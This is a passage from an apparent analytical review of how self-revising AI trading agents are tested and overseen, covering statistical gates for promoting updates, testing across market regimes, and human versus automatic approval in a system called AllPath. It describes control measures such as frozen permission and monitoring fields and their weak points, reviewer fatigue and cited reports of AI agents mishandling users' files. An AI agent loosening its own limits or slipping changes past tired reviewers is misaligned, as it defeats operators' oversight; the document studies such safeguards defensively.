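In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) requires two new samples for every candidate, one to compare it with the version it would replace and one to measure how much the scoring method overstates its performance relative to a more trusted method. In trading, the scoring method might be a backtest, and the more trusted method might use the prices at which real orders were filled. The false-acceptance probability allowed for each test shrinks with the square of the candidate's position in the sequence, so the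 chance of ever accepting a candidate that misses its required margins is at most α.

Lonkar also guards against slow decline. If the gate let each update raise the maximum drawdown by one percentage point over its predecessor's, ten updates could add ten points. The gate therefore compares maximum drawdown and other protected measures with those of a fixed reference version.

In Lonkar's simulations, the scoring method sometimes overrated candidates by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A gate without the second sample then accepted a harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 runs, while the full gate accepted none. The full gate needs a lot of data, however. With 5,000 observations in each sample and no overrating to correct, it accepted only 52.6% of good candidates, even though their true gain was 0.25 and the required gain was 0.05. If each observation were a trading day, collecting 5,000 would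 take 20 years. Lonkar assumes the observations are independent and warns that treating related ones as independent understates the uncertainty.

### Limiting the share of bad promotions

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes a gate, TRUST, that gives a weaker guarantee so that it can accept more updates. TRUST limits the expected share of promotions that lose more than a set tolerance, instead of the chance of any error. Each promotion reduces the amount of the error budget that later tests use. After four promotions, a test at the 5% level uses only one percentage point.

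TRUST reuses one pool of validation data and corrects for this by assuming a cap on how much the reuse inflates scores. The guarantee fails if the true inflation exceeds the cap, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method for finding the right cap from the data.

TRUST, a gate that decides which updates to promote, was tested on question-answering and programming tasks with two LLMs. Of the updates it promoted, 2.78% brought no real improvement, compared with 45.59% for a simpler gate that accepted any candidate with a higher score. The average final gain was 24.8 points with TRUST and 23.6 with the simpler gate. Two gates based on the method of Wu and colleagues accepted only three updates in total across all runs.

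But TRUST's settings allowed an expected 30% of promotions to lose at least ten points of performance. The measured share was far lower, but an operator who relies on the guarantee has to plan for 30%. In trading, a single such promotion could do serious damage.

| Gate | New data for each test? | Guarantee | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| REUSE | No, it reuses one hidden holdout | A limit on the chance of any false promotion | Independent items from a fixed population; the proposer sees only decisions |
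| Statistical Gödel Machine | Normally yes | A limit on the chance of any false promotion | Each test is valid for a candidate fixed beforehand |
| Evidence-Governed Adoption | Yes, two samples | A limit on the chance of any promotion that misses its margins | Independent observations and a sound reference score |
| TRUST | No, it redraws from one pool | A limit on the expected share of promotions with large losses | A known cap on how much reuse inflates scores |

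None of the four papers tested its gate on trading, whether simulated or with real money.

### How often an agent can update

New market data arrive one day at a time, however fast the agent produces candidates. If each test uses only the days since the last update, frequent updates leave each test with very little evidence. The table shows how high the true Sharpe ratio of the difference between the candidate's and the incumbent's returns must be for the candidate to have an 80% chance of passing.

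| Time between updates | At a fixed 5% level | On the tenth test, with a total budget of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 39 | 66 |
| One month | 8.6 | 14 |
| Three months | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| One year | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Three years | 1.4 | 2.4 |

The right-hand column uses the budget α ÷ (k(k + 1)), which leaves 0.045% for the tenth test. Under the same rule, five candidates in a row as good as the edit with a ratio of 1.56 would need a total of about 24 years of new data. An agent that proposes a change every trading night would produce about 6,000 candidates in that time.

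Candidates can share new data if the operator freezes them on the same date and runs them side by side in simulated accounts. Testing eight candidates in the first round would take about 5.3 years, compared with 3.2 years for one, because the gate has to correct for the number of candidates. Even so, premise 3 can hold only for an agent that replaces its policy every few years, not for one that needs a reliable verdict every night.

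An operator who wants nightly updates could test the retraining method instead of each new policy, as a walk-forward test does. If the method is fixed, the agent counts as a single candidate, and one long forward test covers all its nightly changes. Wu and colleagues point out that the result applies only to the method's average performance, so any one night's policy may still be bad. If the agent rewrites the retraining method, the test has to start again.

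## Testing across market regimes

The guarantees in the previous section cover only the population the test data came from. If those data are three years of rising prices, passing shows only that the candidate works when prices rise. Premise 4 is that the market regimes in the test resemble those the candidate will trade in.

### What counts as a regime

Market regimes differ in returns, volatility and correlations. In one regime, shares might rise slowly while bonds gain on days when shares fall. In another, shares and bonds might fall together.

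Volatility describes only part of a market regime. Prices can drift up or down with equally small daily moves, and a policy that always holds shares makes money only when they drift up.

A structural break is a lasting change in how a market works, for example when a central bank gives up a fixed exchange rate. An old regime can return, so data about it stay useful, but data from before a structural break may never apply again. When a market changes, it is hard to tell at the time whether the change will last. *Regime-Switching Models* (Hamilton, 2005) links dramatic breaks in economic data to financial crises and to abrupt changes in government policy.

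A crisis is a single event that can span more than one regime, as the fall and recovery of April 2025 did. The crisis of 2007 to 2009 lasted hundreds of trading days, but it is only one test of how a policy performs in a crisis.

### Fixed rules and hidden regimes

The simplest way to label regimes is with fixed rules. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, a study of four AI agents that mostly traded cryptocurrency. The researchers work for Hygentra, which runs the agents, and the agents do not retrain themselves.

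Each day's label combines a direction and a volatility level. The direction is up if Bitcoin rose over the previous seven days, and down if it fell. The volatility is low, middle or high, depending on where the standard deviation of the last 30 daily returns ranks among all earlier values. Each trade gets the previous day's label, because a day's label depends on its closing price, which isn't known until the day ends.

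Anyone can check such labels, but their cut-offs are arbitrary. A seven-day cut-off, for example, could just as well be 20 days. An agent that can choose the cut-offs can choose ones that make its candidate look good, so the cut-offs belong in the invariant core.

Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, treats the regime as unobserved. Each regime has its own typical growth rate and a fixed probability of switching to another regime in each period. The model is called Markov-switching because the probability of each next regime depends only on the current one. Hamilton applied it to the US economy and found that shifts between positive and negative growth recur and could be used to date recessions objectively.

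The model gives a probability for each regime and updates it whenever new data arrive. This is called filtering. *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, a handbook chapter, sets out the equations, which amount to two steps:

predicted probability of regime j = sum over all regimes i of (last probability of i × probability of moving from i to j)

updated probability of j = predicted probability of j × likelihood of the new return in j ÷ (the same product, summed over all regimes)

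Suppose a market has a calm regime, with a mean daily return of 0.05% and a standard deviation of 0.7%, and a turbulent one, with a mean of −0.1% and a standard deviation of 2%. A calm day follows a calm day 98% of the time, and a turbulent day follows a turbulent day 95% of the time. If the probability of turbulence was 10% yesterday, the predicted probability for today is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 11.3%. If the market then falls 2.5%, which is about 130 times as likely in the turbulent regime as in the calm one, the probability rises to 94%. If it falls 1%, which is about equally likely in both, the probability stays at about 11%.

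The filter can therefore recognise turbulence quickly, but often only after the first large loss.

### Labels that leak the future

Under a common rule, a bear market starts at the price peak before a fall of at least 20% and ends at the low before a rise of at least 20%. Nobody can apply these labels on the day, because they depend on later prices. Bitcoin peaked at $82,210 on 10 May 2026, fell to $58,625 by 30 June and was back at $80,250 in late August, according to Naja and colleagues. Suppose a policy starts with $100,000 at the peak and holds Bitcoin except in bear markets.

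| How the policy switches | Sells at | Buys back at | Value in late August |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the bear-market dates, known only afterwards | $82,210 | $58,625 | $136,900 |
| When each 20% move is complete | $65,768 | $70,350 | $91,300 |
| Never | – | – | $97,600 |

A backtest that used the final dates would show a 37% gain, but the same rule in live trading would have lost more than doing nothing.

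Markov-switching models can leak future information in the same way. Besides filtering, economists use smoothing, which revises the regime probability for each past day using later data. Smoothed probabilities are better for studying the past, but a backtest must not give them to the policy. Even filtered probabilities leak future information if the operator estimated the model's means, volatilities and switching probabilities from the whole history. Naja and colleagues avoid the equivalent mistake by ranking each day's volatility only against that of earlier days.

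Hindsight labels are acceptable for sorting test results once the simulated trading is over. A gate can use them to check how a candidate performed in bear markets, as long as the candidate never had access to the labels and the operator fixed the bear-market dates before looking at the candidate's returns.

### Three rules for passing

Once the gate has a result for each regime, it needs a rule for combining them. It could promote the candidate with the best average, require a candidate to do no worse than the incumbent in every regime, or set a limit on the loss in the worst regime. These rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose the gate tests three candidates over periods of equal length:

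| Policy | Rising | Sideways | Falling | Crisis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | +12% | +3% | −6% | −15% | −1.5% |
| A | +26% | +8% | −4% | −22% | +2.0% |
| B | +13% | +4% | −5% | −14% | −0.5% |
| C | +7% | +2% | −8% | −9% | −2.0% |

A has the best average, but only B does at least as well as the incumbent in every market regime. If the loss limit is 10%, only C passes, and the incumbent would fail too.

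In the average, gains in one regime offset losses in another. The size of the offset depends on how the regimes are weighted, and choosing weights amounts to forecasting how often each regime will occur. A's higher average is also of little use to an operator who has to stop trading after a 20% loss.

Requiring a candidate to match the incumbent in every regime avoids the need to forecast future regimes, but noise will often cause a better candidate to fail. If a candidate is better in all four regimes and has an independent 80% chance of showing it in each, it passes all four comparisons only 41% of the time. Splitting the data also leaves little evidence for rare regimes. If crises make up 5% of a ten-year test, they provide only six months of data, which is too little to estimate a Sharpe ratio reliably.

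A loss limit is easy to check and addresses what most operators fear. But a candidate can meet it by holding cash all year, so it works better as a reason to reject a candidate than as a reason to promote one. A gate could reject any candidate that breaks the limit and then compare the rest with the incumbent.

### How few crises there are

US shares have fallen by more than 20% four times since 2000, in 2000–2002, 2007–2009, 2020 and 2022. Suppose a trading policy with no skill in crises has a one-in-two chance of surviving each fall, independently of the others. Its chance of surviving all four is 1/16, so about six of 100 such policies would do so. A developer who selected one of those six could truthfully report that it had survived every fall of this size since 2000, even though it had no skill in crises.

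The test would need 11 crises to bring the chance that even one of the 100 survives by luck below 5%. At four crises every 25 years, that would take about 69 years. The independence assumption also makes the gate look more effective than it is. If one habit, such as holding a lot of cash, helps in every crisis, more than six will survive.

A large number of trades does not ensure that an agent has been tested across market regimes. The agents that Naja and colleagues studied closed 2,627 positions in 208 days, but that period contained one large fall in Bitcoin and one recovery, and only 34 days had high volatility. It is therefore better to ask for a dated record of market conditions than for a trade count, and to treat an agent as untested in any condition missing from that record.

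Repeating the same test doesn't show how an agent would handle other market regimes. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that repeated runs show how much an LLM's decisions vary, but all use the same market history.

Testing across market regimes conflicts with the remedy for leakage from pre-training, which is to test an LLM only on dates after its training cutoff. Those dates cover perhaps a year or two, and so include very few regimes. Testing on 2008 requires a chronologically consistent model, meaning one trained only on text from before the test period, or some other control for what the LLM has memorized.

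### What two self-revising agents were tested on

Kim and colleagues tested EvolveTrade, the agent that rewrites its own prompt, in six separate months of simulated trading. They chose months after each LLM's training cutoff and labeled each month by market regime. They used GPT-5-mini for the first three months and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the other three. The table compares EvolveTrade with an agent that had the same tools and a fixed prompt.

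| Month | Label | S&P 500 fund | Fixed prompt | EvolveTrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Sideways | +2.9% | +3.3% | +5.1% |
| April 2025 | Fall and recovery | −1.2% | −4.7% | −6.6% |
| September 2025 | Rising | +4.3% | +4.9% | +6.8% |
| November 2025 | Falling | 0.0% | −2.2% | −1.1% |
| February 2026 | Sideways | −1.4% | +2.3% | +2.9% |
| April 2026 | Rising | +9.7% | +4.7% | +3.7% |

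EvolveTrade has the higher average, but it fails the requirement to do at least as well in every regime. It was better in four months and worse in both Aprils. Its average lead is 0.4 percentage points a month with a standard error of 0.6, so the six months are not enough evidence that rewriting the prompt helps.

Kim and colleagues also compared EvolveTrade with other LLM agents and with simple trading rules. It was the best LLM agent in three of the six months, even after a trading cost of 0.1%. But in November 2025, one of those three months, all six simple rules did better, including buying and holding the shares. In April 2026, a fixed-prompt agent without tools made 11.6%. It held an average of 4% of its account in cash that month, while EvolveTrade held 40%.

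A single event can strongly affect the result of a one-month test. On 24 January 2025, EvolveTrade had 2.9% of its account in Nvidia and the fixed-prompt agent had 10.7%. Nvidia fell 17% on the next trading day, which accounts for about 1.1 percentage points of EvolveTrade's 1.8-point lead in January. The regime labels are also imprecise, since the S&P 500 fund ended the "falling" month where it began.

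In a longer run of 50 trading days starting on 2 September 2025, EvolveTrade made 10.6% and the fixed-prompt agent made 8.9%. This run adds little variety in market conditions because it includes the rising month already in the table. Rewriting the prompt more often did not help, as the average return over the three GPT-5-mini months was 0.2% with daily rewriting and 1.8% with rewriting every five days.

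In *MOIRA*, Giannouris, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that trades pairs of US shares. It buys one share and sells a borrowed one, betting that the first will do better, so the overall direction of the market matters less. Before the test, an LLM writes general trading principles from about 27 days of results. Code accepts a revision only if it raises the return on those same days, so this check uses no unseen data. The principles then stay fixed, but the agent keeps notes on its last three trading days. Every 23 trading days, it can also change its pair if the relationship between the two shares has broken down.

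The main backtest covered 75 trading days, from February to May 2025. Giannouris and colleagues ran 13 model configurations with two position-sizing methods and compared them with passive strategies, a statistical rule, a reinforcement-learning policy and another LLM agent. Ten of the 13 configurations beat the passive strategies with one sizing method, and 11 did with the other. The best configuration returned 31.2%.

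Two configurations then went through two further backtests:

| Test | Agent's returns | Best baseline | Agent's Sharpe ratios | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 304 days, January 2025 to March 2026 | 16.2% and 25.4% | 2.6% | 0.61 and 0.83 | 0.9 |
| 75 days, July to October 2025, rising market | 8.4% and 6.2% | 8.4% | 1.93 and 1.27 | 1.8 |

In the long test, both Sharpe ratios were less than one standard error above zero and the maximum drawdowns were 11.1% and 17.4%, though the results look strong next to the baselines. In the rising market, the first configuration beat the reinforcement-learning policy by 0.02 percentage points.

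The three test periods also overlap, because the long one contains both shorter ones, but the main test used a different list of shares. The agent learned new principles in June and July 2025 for the rising market, so that test measures its retraining method rather than whether a single policy still works when the regime changes. Giannouris and colleagues acknowledge that one alternative period does not represent a broad range of regimes.

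Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of LLM trading and checked whether each reported separate results for at least two defined periods. Of the 14 studies to which this question applied, four did according to the review's text, but six did according to its summary table. Eight of the ten studies with real prices and complete dates had no continuous test lasting at least a year.

### A bot that learns by regime

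*Our Trading Bot Rewrites Its Own Rules*, a March 2026 blog post by a developer named Wilson, describes five trading systems that label each result as bull, bear, range or crisis, and change their own settings when a strategy does badly under one label. The post shows how quickly dividing a small sample by regime leaves too few results under each label. The figures are Wilson's own, and the post promotes his software kit and marketplace for AI agents.

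The systems had logged 54 outcomes and made 14 changes, which is fewer than four outcomes per change. Wilson says in a comment that he considers a change proven only after at least ten outcomes in a paper account. Ten outcomes spread evenly over four labels would give each label two or three.

One of the systems, which bets on a prediction market, won five of its six trades (83%), but its account was down 8.7%. The five wins brought in $12.78 in total, and a single hockey bet lost $100. (Wilson calls this system a "paper trader", so the money was probably simulated.) With wins and losses of that size, it would have to win 97.5% of its bets to break even. A system with that win rate would have a 78% chance of winning ten bets in a row, so ten outcomes could not show whether it makes money.

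The repair did not depend on the labels. Wilson's team cut the maximum bet from $100 to about $45.

### Stress scenarios and synthetic histories

An operator with too few real crises to test on can use stress scenarios and synthetic histories. A stress scenario shows how a policy behaves in one chosen crisis, while a synthetic history is an artificial price record with the statistical properties of a real one.

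| Method | What the gate does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Runs the policy through the prices of 2008 | The next crisis will resemble that one |
| Hypothetical shock | Cuts all share prices by, say, 40% overnight | Somebody chose the right shock |
| Block resampling | Joins random stretches of real history, such as 20 days each | The future consists of pieces of the past |
| Simulated regimes | Draws returns from a Markov-switching model | The model has the right regimes and probabilities |
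| Simulated traders | Lets programs trade with each other and with the policy | The programs react as real traders would |

Block resampling preserves the clustering of bad days within each block and can put two crashes in the same year, but it cannot produce a daily move bigger than any in the sample. A Markov-switching model can, although with normal distributions it will make extreme days too rare. Simulated traders are the only method in the table that lets prices react to the policy's own orders, and Xu and colleagues warn that those reactions need calibrating against real trades.

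Testing an LLM agent on a replay of 2008 risks leakage, because its pre-training data may include what happened, while a synthetic price history has no matching news for the model to read. To limit this leakage, Giannouris and colleagues replaced dates with step numbers and told the model not to reconstruct market outcomes from its training. But they left company names in the prompt, and such clues can reveal the period.

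Synthetic data also make a sample look bigger than it is. An operator who generates 10,000 crises from four real ones still has evidence from only four crises.

These methods are therefore more useful for rejecting candidates than for promoting them. A single hypothetical shock would reveal the risk in the policy described earlier, which gained a little every day until it lost 60%.

### Regimes without precedent

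On 19 October 1987, the S&P 500 fell by about 20%. In the 40 years before, it had never fallen by as much as 7% in a day. A gate built the week before could have tested a policy on every day in those 40 years, and on any number of histories resampled from them, without testing it on a one-day fall anywhere near 20%.

A test can reveal a method's weaknesses in the market regimes it covers, but it cannot give an error rate for a regime with no precedent, because there is no sample from which to estimate how often the method fails. Raising the threshold does not change this. *Vibe-Trading* (2026), which describes a system for building trading agents, says that recognising when past results no longer apply is an open problem for agents that learn from their own experience.

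An operator can limit losses without forecasting anything. If the invariant core caps shares at 30% of the account and forbids borrowing and short selling (selling borrowed shares), a 50% crash costs at most 15% of the account. Even if every share became worthless, the loss would be at most 30%. The cap works the same way whether or not such a crash has happened before. It also limits profit, since a 20% rise in share prices adds at most 6% to the account.

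A cap like this limits the loss from each crash, but losses still compound over repeated crashes. If the policy buys back up to a 30% position after each crash, three such crashes leave the account down 39%. The arithmetic also fails for positions with no natural limit on losses, such as short sales, which can lose more than their original value.

Stops are weaker than caps because they depend on somebody buying at the right price. In the record that Naja and colleagues published, losses beyond the planned stops made up only 2.5% of the total loss on losing trades. But only 18% of the trades used real orders, and these began on 21 July, three weeks after Bitcoin's low point, so all the trading during the fall was simulated. The crash backtest of STEWARD's limits was also a simulation.

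Limits also don't ensure that an agent makes money. All four of Hygentra's agents lost money on average in a rising market with low volatility, the regime in which they traded most. The agent with the most trades lost money overall, even though it largely kept to its rules.

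## Human and automatic approval

After a candidate passes the gate, code can apply it immediately or hold it until a person approves it. The benefit of human approval depends on what is still uncertain about the candidate.

- Integrity is whether the change is well formed, permitted and based on the current version of the file. Code can check this more reliably than a reader can.
- Statistical merit is whether the candidate is really better than the incumbent. Answering that takes the tests of the last four sections, since nobody can tell from reading a rule whether its Sharpe ratio is 0.62 or 0.40.
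- Market judgement is whether the reason for the change makes sense in light of things the data don't contain, such as a planned tax or a view of where an industry is heading. Here a person may know something that the gate doesn't.

AllPath has run under both human and automatic approval since August 2026. Zhang, its only operator, is also an author of the study, and no real money was at risk. The gate never tests a revised strategy on past data, so AllPath's record is evidence about integrity and market judgement but not statistical merit.

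### How AllPath changes a strategy

AllPath keeps each strategy in a readable file with four parts. The thesis gives the reason for holding the shares, and the rules set the conditions for buying and selling. The authorisation level determines whether the system responds to a triggered rule by messaging the operator, waiting for approval or trading at once within the risk limits. The status determines whether the system monitors the strategy. AllPath saves every change as a new version and keeps the old versions permanently. During market hours, code checks the rules against live prices every 15 to 60 minutes, without an LLM.

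After the market closes, an LLM reviews the day's trading. It starts from a code-generated summary and, by default, has up to 12 rounds of tool use to investigate further. None of its tools can place an order, approve anything or edit a strategy file. It can add to its own notes, which later sessions read, but it can only propose changes to the trading rules.

A revision takes effect only if it passes three checks:

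- The current file is identical, byte for byte, to the one the LLM worked from.
- The version number goes up.
- Only the thesis and the rules have changed. Authorisation and status are frozen.

The byte check prevents one approval from undoing another. Suppose the LLM drafts two revisions of the same file, one raising a stop from $140 to $150 and one changing a purchase rule. The second draft still contains the $140 stop, so without the check, approving it after the first would restore the old stop. A reviewer assigned to attack the code found this fault before the code went live.

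The freeze prevents the agent from giving itself permission to trade without approval or switching off its monitoring. The agent can still take more risk, because a revised rule can move a stop further from the market price or allow a larger holding.

AllPath also has a circuit breaker for periods when revisions apply automatically. If the account falls too far below its peak, each revision needs human approval again until a person resets the breaker. Trading continues under the rules already in force, including any bad rule that caused the loss. The breaker never tripped, so nobody knows how well it works.

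### Two and a half weeks with human approval

From 11 to 27 August, every revision from the nightly review required the operator's approval. The operator approved four of the six and vetoed two.

The first one corrected a unit error. The Nvidia strategy allowed further purchases only while the holding was below 12, meaning 12% of the account. But the code measured holdings as decimals, with the whole account as 1, so the limit could never stop a purchase. The LLM detected the mismatch and proposed limits in decimals. It also proposed deleting a rule for buying into a rising price, because a purchase under that rule had raised the average cost by 2.4%. The operator approved both changes. A simple range check would also have caught the unit error.

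The LLM proposed the two vetoed revisions after shares in Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC had risen above the prices at which their strategies would buy more. Both revisions would have allowed buying closer to the current price, and Nvidia's would also have raised the limits on the holding. Both passed every check, but the operator rejected them, believing that chip shares move in cycles and that the prices would come back down.

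That belief was outside knowledge that a gate lacks, but it was also an untested forecast. Zhang recorded the reason on 12 September, two to three weeks after the decisions, and reports no returns for either period. Two vetoes are also too few to show whether the operator's judgment was better than chance. If an operator's vetoes were right 60% of the time, it would take about 150 independent vetoes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from coin tossing. At two vetoes every two and a half weeks, that would take more than three and a half years.

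The median delay from proposal to decision was 8.8 hours, and the range was 11 minutes to 80.7 hours. The longest delay spanned a weekend and must have missed at least one trading day. Delays of this length hardly matter for a change to a strategy meant to run for months.

Delay matters more when a person has to approve individual orders. The agent noted lags of roughly 20 to 120 minutes on volatile shares. A rule to sell Micron above $1,050 led to a sale at $1,038, about 1.1% lower, and a rule to buy it below $1,030 led to a purchase at $1,034. The agent concluded that it should treat each trigger as a range of about 1% on either side. In a real account, that would mean accepting the delay as a trading cost.

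### Five weeks of automatic approval

From the evening of 27 August to 2 October, revisions from the nightly review took effect without the operator. There were 56, each applied within about two minutes. Of these, 32 were on the paper account and 24 on a second account, a ledger that mirrors the operator's own holdings and never sends an order. (STEWARD made a similar switch. Its first quarterly cycle ran in a mode that leaves changes for a person to review, and its second in a mode that applies them directly.)

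| | Human approval | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions from the nightly review | 6 | 56 |
| Applied | 4 | 56 |
| Vetoed by the operator | 2 | – |
| Rejected by the gate | 0 | 0 |
| Time to a decision | Median 8.8 hours | About two minutes or less |

The absence of rejections is weak evidence that the revisions were sound. Code also checks the format, version number and frozen parts when the LLM submits a revision, so few faulty ones should reach the final check, and a rule that loses money can pass every check.

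All 56 revisions rewrote a thesis, 49 edited existing rules and 16 added new ones. The stops did not clearly drift towards more risk, since four moved closer to the market price and five moved further away.

The operator could still change strategies by chatting with the agent, and these changes continued to need approval. Of the 57 changes the agent drafted in chat, the operator approved 53 and rejected one, and newer drafts replaced the other three. The operator also used chat to remove 11 of the 19 rules that the nightly review had added on its own, a median of eight days after they took effect.

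Those 11 removals represent at most eight separate decisions. On 31 August the review had added the same exit rule for options to four strategies, and on 8 September the operator removed it from all four. A later review removed two more of the 19 rules, which left six. Some rules were still new when the count ended, so the operator may have removed more since.

Zhang interprets this as review happening later instead of disappearing. The Decoder describes a similar pattern in Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let it run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users.

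Review after the fact suits programming better than trading, because a programmer can often restore a deleted line. A bad trading rule can place orders throughout the eight days before anyone removes it, and removing the rule does not reverse those orders. A removal also doesn't prove that a rule was bad, because the operator may have removed it while reorganising the strategy.

The two periods do not show which arrangement is safer, and Zhang does not claim that they do. Chip shares rallied in August and the market was different in September, so the agent proposed different changes. Two vetoes out of six are compatible with a long-run veto rate from 4% to 78%. The evidence also comes from one person with no money at stake. Someone facing real losses might review more carefully, or might override sensible rules out of anxiety.

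### Faults that passed every check

Some of AllPath's most serious faults had nothing to do with whether anyone approved a change. At one point all four live strategies had the status "draft", so the system did not monitor them. Their stop-losses were off for days while every screen showed the strategies as normal. Because status is frozen to keep the agent from disabling its own monitoring, only the operator could turn monitoring on. The operator found the problem by hand, and the screens now carry a permanent "not monitored" label.

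During the automatic period, the broker's system replied to some option orders with a success code but no order number. AllPath recorded these orders as submitted. Each rule involved could fire only once, so five rules were used up on trades that never happened. The operator noticed the problem while reading the trading journal. AllPath now treats a reply without an order number as an error.

Another fault directly misled the operator. AllPath sent an order at 16:27 on a Monday and showed that as the fill time, but the broker filled the order at 09:34 the next day. For those 17 hours, the operator had false information about the account and would have based any approval on it.

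How well a person can judge a change therefore depends on what the screen shows. Each time the operator opens a proposed revision, AllPath compares it with the current file and warns if the file has changed since the revision was proposed. For an order, it shows how far the price has moved since the rule fired. In its demonstration data, an order from a rule to buy AMD below $155 is waiting for approval while the shares trade at $164.15. Without seeing the price movement, the operator might approve a purchase that the rule no longer supports.

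Many systems ask for approval without showing what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A trading screen that shows a changed line of code but not its effect on positions has the same defect.

Changes that people make also need checks. Naja and colleagues report that during an infrastructure migration at Hygentra, a configuration setting switched off the stop-losses and profit targets of its trading agents from 13 to 25 August. The agents were already placing real orders. No agent had proposed the change, so a gate that checks only agents' proposals would have missed it.

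### How well people review

People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the individual actions Claude Code asked about. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, though Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. This evidence is limited because Anthropic sells the product and was explaining why it had made the automatic check the default, and because the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose.

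Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. A revised trading strategy resembles a plan more than a single action, so the 3% rate may understate how often users would reject one.

Long experience seems to have a similar effect to a long session. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and they wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth than in the first. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. But the agents may have improved, and the study did not measure code quality directly. The median time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 to 13.5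 hours even as the comments got shorter, so AllPath's 8.8 hours don't show how carefully the operator read.

When a reviewer's attention is limited, requiring approval for every action can let more dangerous actions through than requiring it for only some. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. With 125 actions and a decline starting after 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of actions. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, and the study did not test real reviewers.

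AllPath's operator had a lighter load; the nightly review and the chat together produced 113 revisions in the automatic period, or between four and five per trading day. A statistical gate would reduce the number much further, since it rejects nearly everything. An operator who sees only the few candidates that pass has time to read each one properly.

People may not overrule a system well when they have the power to do so. No study of this covers self-retraining trading agents, and the evidence from other fields is mixed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child-maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*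 (2021) reviews a wider range of studies and concludes that both officials and members of the public tend to overrule algorithms in ways that make decisions worse. Individuals differ, however. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, cites a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm.

A field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha is closer to trading. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) summarises its finding that when merchants changed the recommendations of an automated planning system, overall profit fell, but profit rose on growing products with little sales history. If the same holds in markets, an operator's judgement is most useful after a structural break, when the gate has little relevant data, and least useful in ordinary conditions.

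### Asking a person about some changes only

Most intermediate designs sort changes by how much harm they could do. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one in which code refuses some actions, allows others, and sends the rest to a person, depending on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could reverse it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a similar proposal from Microsoft to show people only actions with a high impact or an uncertain outcome.

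Code could sort changes by their effect on the planned loss. Suppose a strategy holds 100 shares at $200 with a stop at $170, for a planned loss of at most $3,000.

| Proposed change | Planned loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the stop to $180 | $2,000 | Apply automatically |
| Lower the stop to $160 | $4,000 | Ask a person |
| Buy 50 more shares at $200, same stop | $4,500 | Ask a person |
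| Let the agent trade without approval | Unknown | Refuse |

The comparison should be with the last version that a person approved. This fixed reference, like the one in Lonkar's gate, prevents small increases from adding up unnoticed.

This rule would have sent both of AllPath's vetoed purchases to the operator, along with the five stops that moved further from the market price. It would probably not have sent the options exit rule that the operator later removed from four strategies, because selling a position lowers the risk. But a change that lowers the planned loss can still be bad. For example, a stop at $180 might sell the shares in an ordinary dip, just before they recover. Changes that don't need the operator's approval should therefore still have to pass the statistical test.

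The operator can also set a deadline for objections, so that a revision takes effect at the next market open unless the operator objects. On a normal weeknight, this leaves 17.5 hours to respond, about twice AllPath's median delay. But if the operator is away, every revision takes effect without review. It is safer to treat silence as approval only for changes that lower risk, and as refusal for the rest. Automatically approved rules could also expire after two weeks unless the operator renews them, which would set a deadline for reviewing them.

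Whichever changes the operator reviews, they should be able to veto a candidate that passed the gate but not promote one that failed. Vetoes may lose some good candidates, but letting an operator override failures removes the gate's protection against false promotions. Operators are most tempted to promote a failed candidate after a run of losses, when almost any new policy looks better than the current one.

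Operators can measure their own attention too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and moving reviewers between tasks. An operator who works alone can't rotate with anyone, but a colleague or a program could insert an occasional revision with a known fault, as Anthropic did with its testers. If the operator approves seven out of ten of these, the approval step adds little besides delay.

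## Moving from simulated trading to full capital

A candidate that passes the gate and is not vetoed has traded only in simulation. Premise 5 is that its results will hold when it places real orders at full size. A staged release tests this premise in four steps, and EU rules on algorithmic trading require a similarly controlled deployment.

- In shadow trading, the candidate runs on live data next to the incumbent. Code records the orders it would have sent, but sends none of them.
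- In a paper account, a simulator fills those orders at live prices and keeps track of cash and holdings, so each decision starts from the results of earlier ones.
- With a small real allocation, the candidate sends real orders using perhaps 1% of the capital.
- With full allocation, it directs all the capital that the incumbent had.

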